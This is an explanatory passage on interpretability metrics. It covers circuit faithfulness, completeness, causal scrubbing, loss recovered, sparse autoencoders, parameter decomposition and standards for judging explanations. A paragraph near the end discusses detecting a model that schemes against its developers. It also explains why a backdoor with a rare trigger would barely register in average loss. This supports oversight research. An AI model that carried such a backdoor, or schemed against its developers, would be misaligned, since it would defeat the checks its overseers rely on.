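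The 87% also depends on what the researchers left in place. They kept every MLP layer, and the model could no longer do the task when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first. They replaced each ablated head's activity with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so these heads still passed on information about the grammar. The score therefore measures how well the 26 heads handle the names while much of the rest of the model still contributes. Those heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each belongs to the circuit only at certain token positions, so the circuit contains just 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

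Because F is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on every prompt, and a circuit has a logit difference of 6 on half of them and 1 on the other half, the circuit's faithfulness is 100% even though it is off by 2.5 on every prompt.

Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Barez and colleagues warn that this makes such ratios harder to analyse, especially when the denominator is close to zero. Rai and colleagues used a fast automatic method to find circuits for seven variants of indirect object identification in GPT-2. On the same variants, these circuits scored between −0.85 and 0.40. Three scored below zero, which is worse than an empty circuit.

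### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can leave out half of a mechanism. If a model has two identical pathways for a task, and either is enough to perform it, a circuit with only one of them reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly.

GPT-2 small has something like this. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and defined a test for such omissions. A circuit is complete if, for every subset K of its parts,

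|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. In the example with two pathways, removing the known one leaves the circuit with nothing, while the full model carries on with the other.

Nobody can check every subset, since even 26 heads have about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the differences were small. They then searched for bad cases by adding one part at a time to the set being removed, to make the difference as large as possible. The circuit and the model then differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's performance, or almost the gap between a working model and a useless one.

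"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads and two heads that push against the right answer (one of them L10H7, the copy-suppression head). The simpler circuit was only 0.1 away from the full model, so it looks better than the fuller circuit on faithfulness alone. It did much worse on the completeness test with random subsets and whole groups, though the search for bad cases found similarly large failures in both circuits.

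Minimality is the reverse check, for parts that a circuit doesn't need. A part v passes if the researchers can find some subset K of the other parts for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large enough to matter. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This is a generous test, because the researchers may choose a different K for each part. It rules out idle heads, but a head that passes may still contribute very little.

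### Testing what each part passes on

A circuit can include the right heads and have the same faithfulness even if researchers are wrong about what those heads do. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests the explanation. Barez and colleagues describe it as replacing activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is true, then checking whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

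An invented bracket classifier shows the steps. The model reads a string of brackets and answers whether it is balanced.

1. The researchers write down which parts matter and what each passes on. Here, part P passes on whether there are as many opening as closing brackets, and part Q passes on whether a closing bracket ever comes too early.
2. For a test string such as "(()())", they pick a donor string for each part, which has to match the test string only in what that part passes on. P's donor could be "))((", which has equal numbers, and Q's could be "(((", which never closes too early.
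3. They run the model on the donors and copy P's activation from the first and Q's from the second. All the parts that the hypothesis leaves out get activations from random strings.
4. They let the model finish its computation from these activations and compare its answer with the right one for the test string.

Neither donor is balanced, so if the model still answers "balanced", that is good evidence that it combines the two pieces of information as claimed. If the model is right on 95% of strings normally, 50% when every activation comes from random strings, and 86% under scrubbing, the hypothesis recovers 36 of the 45 percentage points lost, or 80%. When the hypothesis also covers how P gets its information, the researchers make the same kind of swap in the parts that feed into P.

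The same test could apply to the induction circuit that continues "D" with "urs". If the first head stores only the previous token, researchers should be able to replace its activation at "urs" with one from any other passage where "D" came just before, without making the model's predictions worse. If the predictions do get worse, the head is probably passing on more than the previous token. But a vague hypothesis can pass this test easily. If researchers claim only that the head passes on something about the whole passage so far, they can swap in activations only from nearly identical passages, which are unlikely to make the predictions much worse.

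### Coverage within a behaviour

An average doesn't show how many prompts a circuit matters for. Barez and colleagues propose counting them. For a set of parts S and a prompt x, they define an effect

s(S, x) = performance on x − performance on x with S ablated

and then, for a behaviour B,

Coverage(S, B) = share of prompts x in B with |s(S, x)| ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest effect that counts as meaningful. In an invented case, ablating a circuit changes the logit difference by at least 0.5 on 920 of 1,000 prompts and by at least 1 on 700 of them. Coverage is 92% or 70%, depending on τ. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds like this may lack a theoretical basis.

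Coverage is measured as a share of B, not of everything the model does. If B makes up 2% of a model's prompts, 92% coverage of B is at most 1.84% of all prompts, assuming the test prompts resemble the ones users send. Wang and colleagues built their test prompts from 15 templates. When they added a sentence that also repeated the correct name, the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They had used their knowledge of the circuit to design these prompts, so the result is some evidence for the circuit, but they say they don't fully understand what the model does on them.

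Coverage also measures whether parts matter without explaining what they do. The first MLP layer was the only MLP layer that GPT-2 small needed for this task. Ablating it would probably have a large effect on nearly every prompt, giving it nearly full coverage of this task and perhaps of many other behaviours. Barez and colleagues therefore include a separate specificity score, which divides the effect on behaviour B by the total effect on B and a set of control behaviours. If ablating a circuit harms six behaviours equally, its specificity for each is one sixth.

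### How much the score depends on the test

All these scores require ablation, which can do two kinds of damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call them deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, for example when an activation from another prompt makes later layers respond to the wrong name. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the model relied on the ablated part.

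To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace each ablated part with a constant and fit the constants so that the model does as well as possible. On indirect object identification, ablating a typical head or MLP layer this way did 33% as much damage as replacing it with its average, 18% as much as using its value on a random prompt, and 11% as much as using zero.

The choice of ablation can change how good a whole circuit looks. With fitted constants, the best circuit Li and Janson found at the size of the hand-made one had an error only 29% lower, so the hand-made circuit looks close to the best possible. With the other kinds of ablation, they found smaller circuits whose error was about 85% lower, so the hand-made circuit looks poor. They argue that fitted constants are the fairer test, since a constant carries no information about the prompt. That seems right for measuring what the model needs.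 But the model may never produce the fitted values itself, so a good score doesn't show that the circuit works the same way in the intact model.

Researchers must also decide which connections to keep. An automatic search may select only a few of a head's outgoing connections, but in many tests researchers keep them all. Makou and colleagues compared the two approaches on their copying circuits and found that keeping all the connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also cite Miller and colleagues (2024), who showed that scores depend on the ablation method and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs.

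The circuit that a search finds can change with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated automatic searches on three standard tasks in three small models. For each, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts.

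Circuits from freshly generated datasets were more alike, with an index of 0.79. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, but the average in their own resampling test is well below that.

Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. Seven combinations of settings each produced a circuit for the task of picking a later year in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Six of these circuits had error rates of 19% or 20%, but their overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 9% to 100%, so the error rate is no basis for choosing among the six.

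The circuit with the higher score is sometimes the worse one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made many variants of four published circuits by swapping some parts for others, keeping the size the same. They measured each variant's faithfulness, meaning how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts, and its behaviour, meaning how often it gave the full model's answer on another set. They then counted the pairs of variants in which the more faithful one did worse on behaviour.

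This happened in 4% to 8% of pairs, depending on the task, when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 19% to 53% when they were zeros. The 53% was for the task of picking a later year, where going by faithfulness worked about as well as chance. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the rate was 13% to 24% even with activations from other prompts.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these reversals to the altered inputs that the circuit's parts receive during the test. They picked 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the full model's original signals. In 96 of them, the ranking then favoured the circuit that behaved better. However, their measure of behaviour also relies on ablation, so the circuit it rates higher isn't necessarily closer to the true mechanism. The safest conclusion is that two reasonable scores often give different results.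 For example, the published circuit for indirect object identification gave the full model's answer on 99% of their test prompts, but reached only 87% of the logit difference in the original study.

### Circuits that share their parts

If circuits shared no parts, researchers could at least add up the parts they had explained. Li and Subramani measured how separate the circuits are for their six tasks, which included addition, indirect object identification and school science questions.

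For each task, they found the most important 10% of parts on each of 1,000 examples. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in that 10% on at least half of the examples. They then ablated one circuit at a time by setting it to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task. The table shows how much more accuracy a task lost, on average, when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's.

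| Parts in the circuit | First search method | Second search method |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For circuits made of attention heads and whole layers, it hardly mattered which task the circuit came from. The conclusion was the same when the outputs of parts were replaced with averages instead of zeros. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. Much of each circuit may therefore consist of general-purpose parts that the model needs for almost anything.

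This doesn't make the circuits wrong. Li and Subramani point out that models may really reuse the same operations across tasks, which could help them generalise. They cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium, which found that the circuits for indirect object identification and a coloured-objects task shared 78% of their heads and interpreted this as evidence of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani also found heavy overlap between the circuits for addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common, so shared parts alone are weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

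Different circuits can describe the same mechanism. The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted seem to do this, and even repeated searches on the same kind of token gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the team trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different parts, the tests detected the difference. Researchers should therefore test each circuit on the other's prompts before counting the two as separate explained mechanisms. Makou and colleagues suggest finding the stable part of a circuit by repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

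### Why task scores don't add up

Each faithfulness score is a share of performance on its own task, so scores of 90% on ten tasks are shares of ten different totals. Weighting the tasks by how often they occur doesn't fully fix this, because an average score of 90% can come from a circuit that is slightly off on every prompt or completely wrong on some, so it doesn't measure the share of prompts the circuit gets right. The weighted average would also cover only the tasks researchers chose to study. Measuring the loss on all text avoids separate totals, but it is a different test from the ones that produced these scores.

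Suppose two teams study the same task in a model with 144 heads. Each finds a circuit of 20 heads that gives the full model's answer on 90% of the task's prompts, and the circuits share 16 heads. The task makes up 2% of what users ask.

| What is counted | Adding the two circuits | Counting each item once |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the task | 180% | 90% to 100% |
| All prompts | 3.6% | 1.8% to 2% |
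| Heads | 40 of 144 (28%) | 24 of 144 (17%) |
| Tasks | 2 | 1 |

The 180% is obviously a mistake. The 28% of heads is also wrong, because it counts the 16 shared heads twice, but that error is harder to see. The range for prompts depends on whether the two circuits fail on the same prompts. If they do, the second circuit adds no prompts, although it contains four new heads.

If the circuits are instead for two different tasks, each 2% of use, the teams can add the prompts and get 3.6%, as long as the test prompts are typical of real ones. They still can't add the heads, because the circuits share 16 of them. If those 16 are general-purpose, anything specific to each task must lie in its circuit's other four heads or in how the model uses the shared ones.

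## Measuring how much of the model's loss is recovered

Unlike scores on separate tasks, prediction loss on ordinary text gives every explanation of a model the same total. The usual score is

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_explained) / (L_baseline − L_model)

L_model is the full model's average loss on the text. L_baseline is the loss when researchers remove what they want to explain, or replace the model with something much simpler. L_explained is the loss when they use the explanation instead. An explanation scores 100% if L_explained equals L_model, and 0% if it equals L_baseline.

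In most of these tests, the "explanation" is a set of learned parts, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers run the parts using the exact numbers they produce, so nobody has to know what any part means. A stricter test would make the prediction using only written descriptions of what each part does. A score on the easier test is roughly the largest share of the performance that people could account for if they understood every part.

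### One explanation, three scores

A hypothetical model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 when an explanation replaces the computation it describes. The fraction of loss recovered depends on the baseline used for comparison.

| Baseline | Baseline's loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model with the explained part ablated | 10 | 97% |
| Simple statistics about which words follow which | 5 | 90% |
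| A smaller language model | 3.3 | 33% |

If the smaller model had a loss of 3.1, the score would be −100%, because the explanation would predict worse than the smaller model.

Anyone who knows the losses can convert one score into another. If R is the score against a baseline with loss L_b, the score R′ against a baseline with loss L_b′ follows from

1 − R′ = (1 − R) · (L_b − L_model) / (L_b′ − L_model)

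Moving from the first baseline in the table to the third raises the unexplained share from 3% to 67%, a factor of 7/0.3, or about 23. Researchers who publish the losses themselves, rather than only a percentage, therefore let readers choose their own baseline.

For the baseline, researchers set activations to zero, replace them with averages, compare with word frequencies, or start from a model with random weights. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) object to using zeroed activations as the baseline for autoencoders trained on the residual stream. Setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the earlier layers computed, which makes the loss so high that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

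### Why most of the loss is easy to recover

An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, that gives a loss of about 10.8. A model can remove much of this loss by learning which tokens are common and which tend to follow one another, long before it learns any facts or can follow an argument.

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) gives an extreme example in *Dmitry's Koan*. An n-gram model predicts the next token from how often each sequence of n tokens occurs in a body of text. He writes that n-grams of up to three or four tokens explain almost all the difference in loss between a transformer with random weights and an 80-billion-parameter Llama model. Yet the n-gram model predicts worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which is tiny by current standards. A researcher who knew only that Llama uses the statistics of common phrases could therefore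 claim to have explained nearly all of Llama.

Abilities that people care about can have almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose that being able to do arithmetic lowers a model's loss by 3 on one token in 10,000. The average loss falls by 0.0003, which is about 0.004% of a gap of 7 between the baseline's loss and the model's. An explanation that left out arithmetic completely could therefore still recover almost all of the loss.

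Vaintrob concludes that researchers can only interpret a network at a given level of precision, and that they should state that level. He doesn't think they should aim for 100%, because some of a model's performance comes from memorising particular passages, such as a quotation from obscure genre fiction that fans have posted a few dozen times. Memorising the quotation helps the model predict it, but nobody needs to explain how the model does this.

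He himself suggests choosing a level of loss, finding a weaker version of the same model with that loss, such as an earlier training checkpoint, and checking whether a finding also holds there. If it does, the finding doesn't depend on what the model learned afterwards. Researchers could do this for a circuit or a whole-model explanation, but they would need the checkpoints, which developers often don't release.

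### Converting loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues propose reporting a percentage of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of a percentage of loss. They take the compute needed to train a language model that predicts as well as the explanation does, and divide it by the compute used to train the original model.

An invented training curve shows how the conversion works. Let c be the share of the original compute, and let the loss be

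L(c) = 2 + c^(−0.1)

At c = 1 the loss is 3.0, as in the example above. The explanation recovered 97% of the loss against the ablated model, but its loss of 3.2 only matches that of a model trained with 16% of the compute. The smaller model, with a loss of 3.3, took 7% of the compute, and the word statistics, with a loss of 5, correspond to about 0.002%.

The gap is just as wide in Gao and colleagues' own results. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. Replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to replacing them with zeros. But by their compute measure, the altered GPT-4 was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

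OpenAI's autoencoder replaced the activations at one point in GPT-4, and all the layers before and after it ran as usual. The 10% therefore measures how much performance survives that one replacement, not how much of GPT-4 OpenAI understood in 2024. If OpenAI had put similar autoencoders at every layer, the errors would probably have compounded.

Converting loss to compute also makes scores near the top of the scale sensitive to small errors in the measured loss. On the invented curve, an explanation with a loss of 3.01 would score 91%, so an error of 0.01 moves the score by nine percentage points. Researchers also need to know how loss falls with compute for models of the same kind, and for commercial models usually only the developer knows this.

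### What an autoencoder leaves out

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders often report unexplained variance instead of loss. This compares the activations with their reconstruction and ignores the model's predictions:

unexplained variance = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation vector, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the average activation. Gao and colleagues use this version, which also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the activations have an average squared length of 100, of which 80 comes from a constant offset that is the same for every token. A reconstruction with an average squared error of 5 then leaves 5/20, or 25%, of the variance unexplained, but dividing by the full 100 would give 5%.

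Unexplained variance is also an unreliable guide to loss. Gao and colleagues compared several kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2 small and found that, at the same unexplained variance, their own kind worsened the model's predictions less than the others did. Presumably the others' errors were in directions that matter more to later layers.

The unexplained part, or residue, could simply consist of features that the autoencoder had no room for. In that case a bigger autoencoder would eventually capture it. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 autoencoders that gives some idea of how far this would go. With n features in total and k active at a time,

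unexplained variance = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but n doesn't appear in the second. With 128 active features, the formula gives these values:

| Features in the dictionary | First term | Second term | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 16% | 18% | 34% |
| About 16.8 million | 5% | 18% | 23% |
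| Unlimited | 0% | 18% | 18% |

If the formula holds for dictionaries of any size, an infinitely large one would still miss more than three quarters of what the 16.8-million-feature autoencoder misses. This is very uncertain, because it extrapolates far beyond the size of any dictionary trained so far. Allowing more features to be active reduces the remaining error only slowly, and makes each explanation longer.

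Gao and colleagues hadn't been sure there would be a floor. They suggest that activations may contain some other kind of structure, which a short list of active features can't capture, or in the extreme case plain noise. If the floor is noise, researchers can ignore it, and the fraction understood is higher than it looks. If it is structure, they are missing part of how the model works, and larger dictionaries of the same kind won't help.

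The drop to 10% of the compute suggests that the residue as a whole is not just noise, because removing harmless noise should not hurt GPT-4 so much. This isn't conclusive, since a reconstruction can also hurt the model by giving later layers inputs unlike any in training. The error nodes in an attribution graph contain the same kind of residue, so whether it is noise also affects how much is missing from a graph with large error nodes.

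### Breaking up the weights

Autoencoders describe a model's activations rather than the weights that compute them, and they leave their reconstruction error as a separate term. Parameter decomposition tries to split all of the model's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) first applied it to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Most of the core team work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

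Their model is very small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 internal weight matrices as

W = Σ u(c)·v(c)ᵀ + Δ

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which measures how far the incoming activations point in direction v(c) and writes that amount in direction u(c). Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million of the 67 million parameters.

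The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 ended up having any effect. On an average token, the model needs 205 of these, or about 2%. A second network selects them by giving every subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at each token.

The pieces of a decomposition can add up to the model's weights without being meaningful. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a hypothetical decomposition with a separate piece for every passage in the training data, each built to give the right output on that passage alone. It would recover 100% of the loss on that data, but it would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works.

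To rule this out, they require that the output hardly change, whichever combination of unimportant subcomponents is switched on. During training, they set each subcomponent to a strength between its importance and 1, so one with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. They choose some combinations of strengths at random and search for others that change the output most. The invented pieces in the lookup table would fail this test, because switching on a thousand of them at once would ruin the output.

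### How much performance the pieces keep

Bushnaq and colleagues report the loss for several ways of running the pieces, all without the leftover Δ. They convert each loss to compute by finding the point in training when the model had the same loss. The third column is calculated from their figures, using as a baseline the loss of 10.8 from a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens.

| Which subcomponents run | Loss | Loss recovered against a uniform guess | Training compute recovered |
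|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All of them, at full strength | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| Each at a random strength no lower than its importance | 2.84 | 98.4% | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8% |

The 82% is the least informative of these figures because it comes from running all the pieces at once, which shows only that they add up to nearly the original weights. The 12% is a better measure of the explanation because it comes from running the model on only the pieces supposedly needed for each token.

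The 27% is odd because the subcomponents with an importance of 0 should make no difference, yet the model predicts better when they run at random strengths, averaging half, than when they are off. They probably contribute something together, even if the model could work without any one of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published figure for compute recovered, Gao and colleagues' autoencoder. They think their 8% to 27% compares well with its 10%, because they replaced almost the whole model, while Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one point. But they acknowledge that this assumes the two models' developers used training compute about equally efficiently. The two figures are also defined slightly differently. A model stopped partway through training is often worse than one whose developers planned for that amount of compute, so comparing a decomposition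 with earlier versions of the same model probably makes the decomposition look somewhat better.

Model size matters even more. GPT-4 is much larger than a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error. Nobody yet knows whether a decomposition of a commercial model's weights would keep 12% or much less.

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched harder for damaging combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's predictions moved. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, compared with about 67 when all the weight matrices are deleted. So a deliberately chosen combination of changes can wreck the model even when it affects only supposedly unimportant pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the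 decomposition to hold up better, but they don't think it should withstand every attack, because an attack can exploit tiny interference that never matters in practice. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

### How much of the decomposition people have read

The figures for compute measure what the pieces can do, whether or not anyone understands them. People have understood far less.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced two behaviours through the whole model, one of which is the choice of pronoun in "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One way to explain this is to look for the smallest set of subcomponents that produces "her" with everything else switched off. The researchers did this and found six, in two pathways. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun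 more likely.

These six pieces give "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than the full model's. Their loss on this token is 0.11, compared with the model's 0.53, so loss recovered would be above 100% against any baseline that does worse than the model. This overstates how much the six pieces explain, because the rest of the network is off and can't counteract them. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to switch other pieces back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

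For their main analysis, Bushnaq and colleagues used a set of 150 subcomponents chosen to survive such attacks. The set was not quite complete, since the worst combination still lowered the probability to 0.443. They describe the set's two main pathways and don't try to explain the rest. They did the same kind of analysis for closing an angle bracket, which took 158 subcomponents, and traced it in more detail.

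If they had fully explained both sets, and the sets had no subcomponents in common, they would have explained 308 of 9,972 subcomponents, or about 3%. They also studied several pieces of one attention layer closely and used a language model to label subcomponents, though they point out cases where a label misses what the subcomponent does. They say they explored only a small number of the model's behaviours. Their explanations show which pieces influence which, and roughly how strongly, but they don't give an algorithm that someone could use to work out the model's output without running the model.

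The decomposition may still be useful for counting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the method's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of pieces in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number of features in transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. A total that doesn't depend on the researcher's settings would be a much better denominator than dictionary size. But the count here still depends on the threshold for being in use, and the figure of 9,972 comes from a looser threshold than the 6,500 to 7,000.

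### How high the score has to be

In a 2023 online dialogue called *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Neel Nanda debated the value of this research with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Much of their disagreement was about what percentage would count as success.

Greenblatt thinks the results so far are very bad. He has argued that explanations usually perform worse than far smaller models, even though researchers pick targets that suit them. He would be much more impressed by decent results on randomly chosen parts of a model, even if they took an enormous amount of work. His bar for such a part is an understanding equivalent to 90% of the training compute. On the invented curve above, that means recovering 99.8% of the loss relative to the ablated model.

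The sceptics' main argument is that an explanation could account for most of GPT-4's performance and still miss everything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-2 can't, because those abilities could lie in the last few percent. If the baseline is a model with its activations averaged out, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4. One sceptic estimated that, against a baseline of simple word statistics, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of the loss brings GPT-4 down to the level of GPT-3.5, though he added that he should check the numbers.

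Nanda found this compelling but was unconvinced that researchers need to get close to 99%. He expects models to consist of many dull rules of thumb that interact in messy ways, and thinks reaching that figure would be extraordinary. He also suggested measuring what share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is recovered. The reply, which the conversion formula confirms, was that this only rescales the same number. The disagreement is about how large that number has to be.

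His better reply, I think many readers will feel, concerns where the difference lies.

Nanda argued that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1% better everywhere, and that explanations should be tested on those things. One of the sceptics gave programming as an example. If GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation that solved 40% would have to contain something GPT-3.5 lacks. He doubted that anyone could produce such an explanation, because so much of the model is involved in writing a program.

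They also disagreed about why explanations lose performance. Nanda suspected that some of the loss comes from clumsy ablations, which push the model into states that never occur in normal use. If so, the explanation may be better than its score suggests. The sceptics saw no reason to assume this, since an explanation that is wrong in some important way would lose performance too. One of them was open in theory to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which might avoid the problem Nanda described.

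Estimates of understanding can differ widely even for a familiar mechanism such as induction heads. One sceptic guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of what these heads do. He also guessed that replacing the heads with a short program that does strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of the loss, and another participant said this fitted their results from causal scrubbing. The two guesses are compatible if the first few percent of understanding gives most of the easy gains in recovered loss.

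The later figures mostly support the sceptics. Gao and colleagues' 10% and Bushnaq and colleagues' 12% are far below 90%, and neither figure required anyone to write down what the parts do. But Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed nearly all of their model, so the complaint about hand-picked targets applies to their case studies and not to their 12%.

Even an explanation with a very high score could miss what matters most. Nanda was pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive, which he thought would take something like 99.9%. Possibly, though, a model scheming against its developers would probably reason about it on a sizeable fraction of inputs, so nobody could explain 99.9% of the loss without finding that reasoning. This is less reassuring for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained the model to show in response to a rare trigger. If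 the trigger affects one token in a million, and leaving the backdoor out of the explanation adds 10 to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by 0.00001.

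## Deciding whether an explanation counts as understanding

A circuit that contains every part of a model has a faithfulness of 100% and recovers 100% of the loss because it is the whole model, but it explains nothing. Narrowing the circuit down isn't enough either. The Google DeepMind team located the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport but could not explain how those layers do it.

Estimating the fraction of a model's behaviour that is understood requires a standard for judging explanations as well as a denominator. Possible standards range from a researcher's own satisfaction to a mathematical proof. The same explanation can meet one standard and fail another, and so far the strictest standards work only on tiny networks.

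### A researcher's satisfaction

The easiest standard to apply is the judgement of the person who studied the prompt, which is how Anthropic's researchers arrived at "about a quarter". That person has seen all the evidence and may notice a gap that no formula would detect. But they probably want their own work to have succeeded, and nobody else can tell how strict they were.

A second grader makes the bar easier to see. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently people interpret the same explanation, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

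κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 25 of 100 explanations and give the same verdict on 80 of them. Graders who each passed a quarter of the explanations at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.47. Both graders pass 15 of the explanations, so the fraction understood is 15% if both must pass an explanation and 35% if one pass is enough.

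Even perfect agreement would not show that the explanations are right, since researchers with the same training can find the same wrong story convincing.

### Better predictions

Barez and colleagues also propose testing whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on inputs they haven't seen:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

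If people predict the model's answer 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the utility is 15 percentage points. A similar measure, debugging utility, compares how often people fix a model's errors with and without the explanation.

These tests depend on who makes the predictions, though not on whether the explanation feels satisfying. Some evidence comes from self-explanations, in which a model describes its own reasoning in words. Researchers can test these in the same way as explanations based on circuits. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used language models as the predictors. The stronger predictors gained about 5 points from the explanations and the weaker ones gained 11 to 12, because the stronger ones already predicted well without help. If the pass mark were a gain of 10 points, the same explanations would pass with the weaker predictors and fail with the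 stronger ones.

Some of the gain may also have little to do with the reasoning in the explanations. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the model to change its answer when the question changed. The explanations roughly halved this error, but a reminder that the model seldom changes its answer might have achieved part of that reduction.

Explanations can also make predictions worse. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions. An explanation could help when it contained a rule that the model also applied to the follow-up. But some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that didn't affect the model's answer. An average utility near zero could therefore mean the explanations did nothing, or that they helped some people and misled others.

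You can also predict a model's outputs well without knowing anything about its internals. Suppose a set of rules based on n-gram statistics, such as "after 'once upon a', predict 'time'", gives the model's top prediction for 70% of the tokens in a collection of children's stories. The rules would do very well on the prediction test, but they describe the text the model learned from. They don't show which heads and MLP layers produce "time", or whether the model has stored the phrase or recognises the beginning of a fairy tale. They might work just as well for another model with different mechanisms.

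Researchers can make the test harder by asking people to predict how changes inside the model, such as ablating a particular head, will affect its output. N-gram rules don't help people make these predictions. Such studies would be expensive, though, and Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in other fields, or the reverse.

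### A short proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judged explanations by whether they lead to short proofs about a model's accuracy. They trained 151 copies of a very small transformer, with one attention head and no MLP layers, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attended more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copied the number it attended to most.

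The simplest proof of the model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the model. For example, they showed that they needed to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, because the model's answers on those settle whether it must be right on the others. The shorter proofs guarantee less:

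| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Simplify further, using more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without knowing which parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees have to be considered together. Checking every input gives a perfect guarantee but a very long proof, while a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but useless. A good explanation improves the guarantee without lengthening the proof. In the last two rows, knowing that some parts of the calculation barely vary doubles the guaranteed accuracy with a proof of about the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can be applied to any mechanistic explanation, however researchers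 found it.

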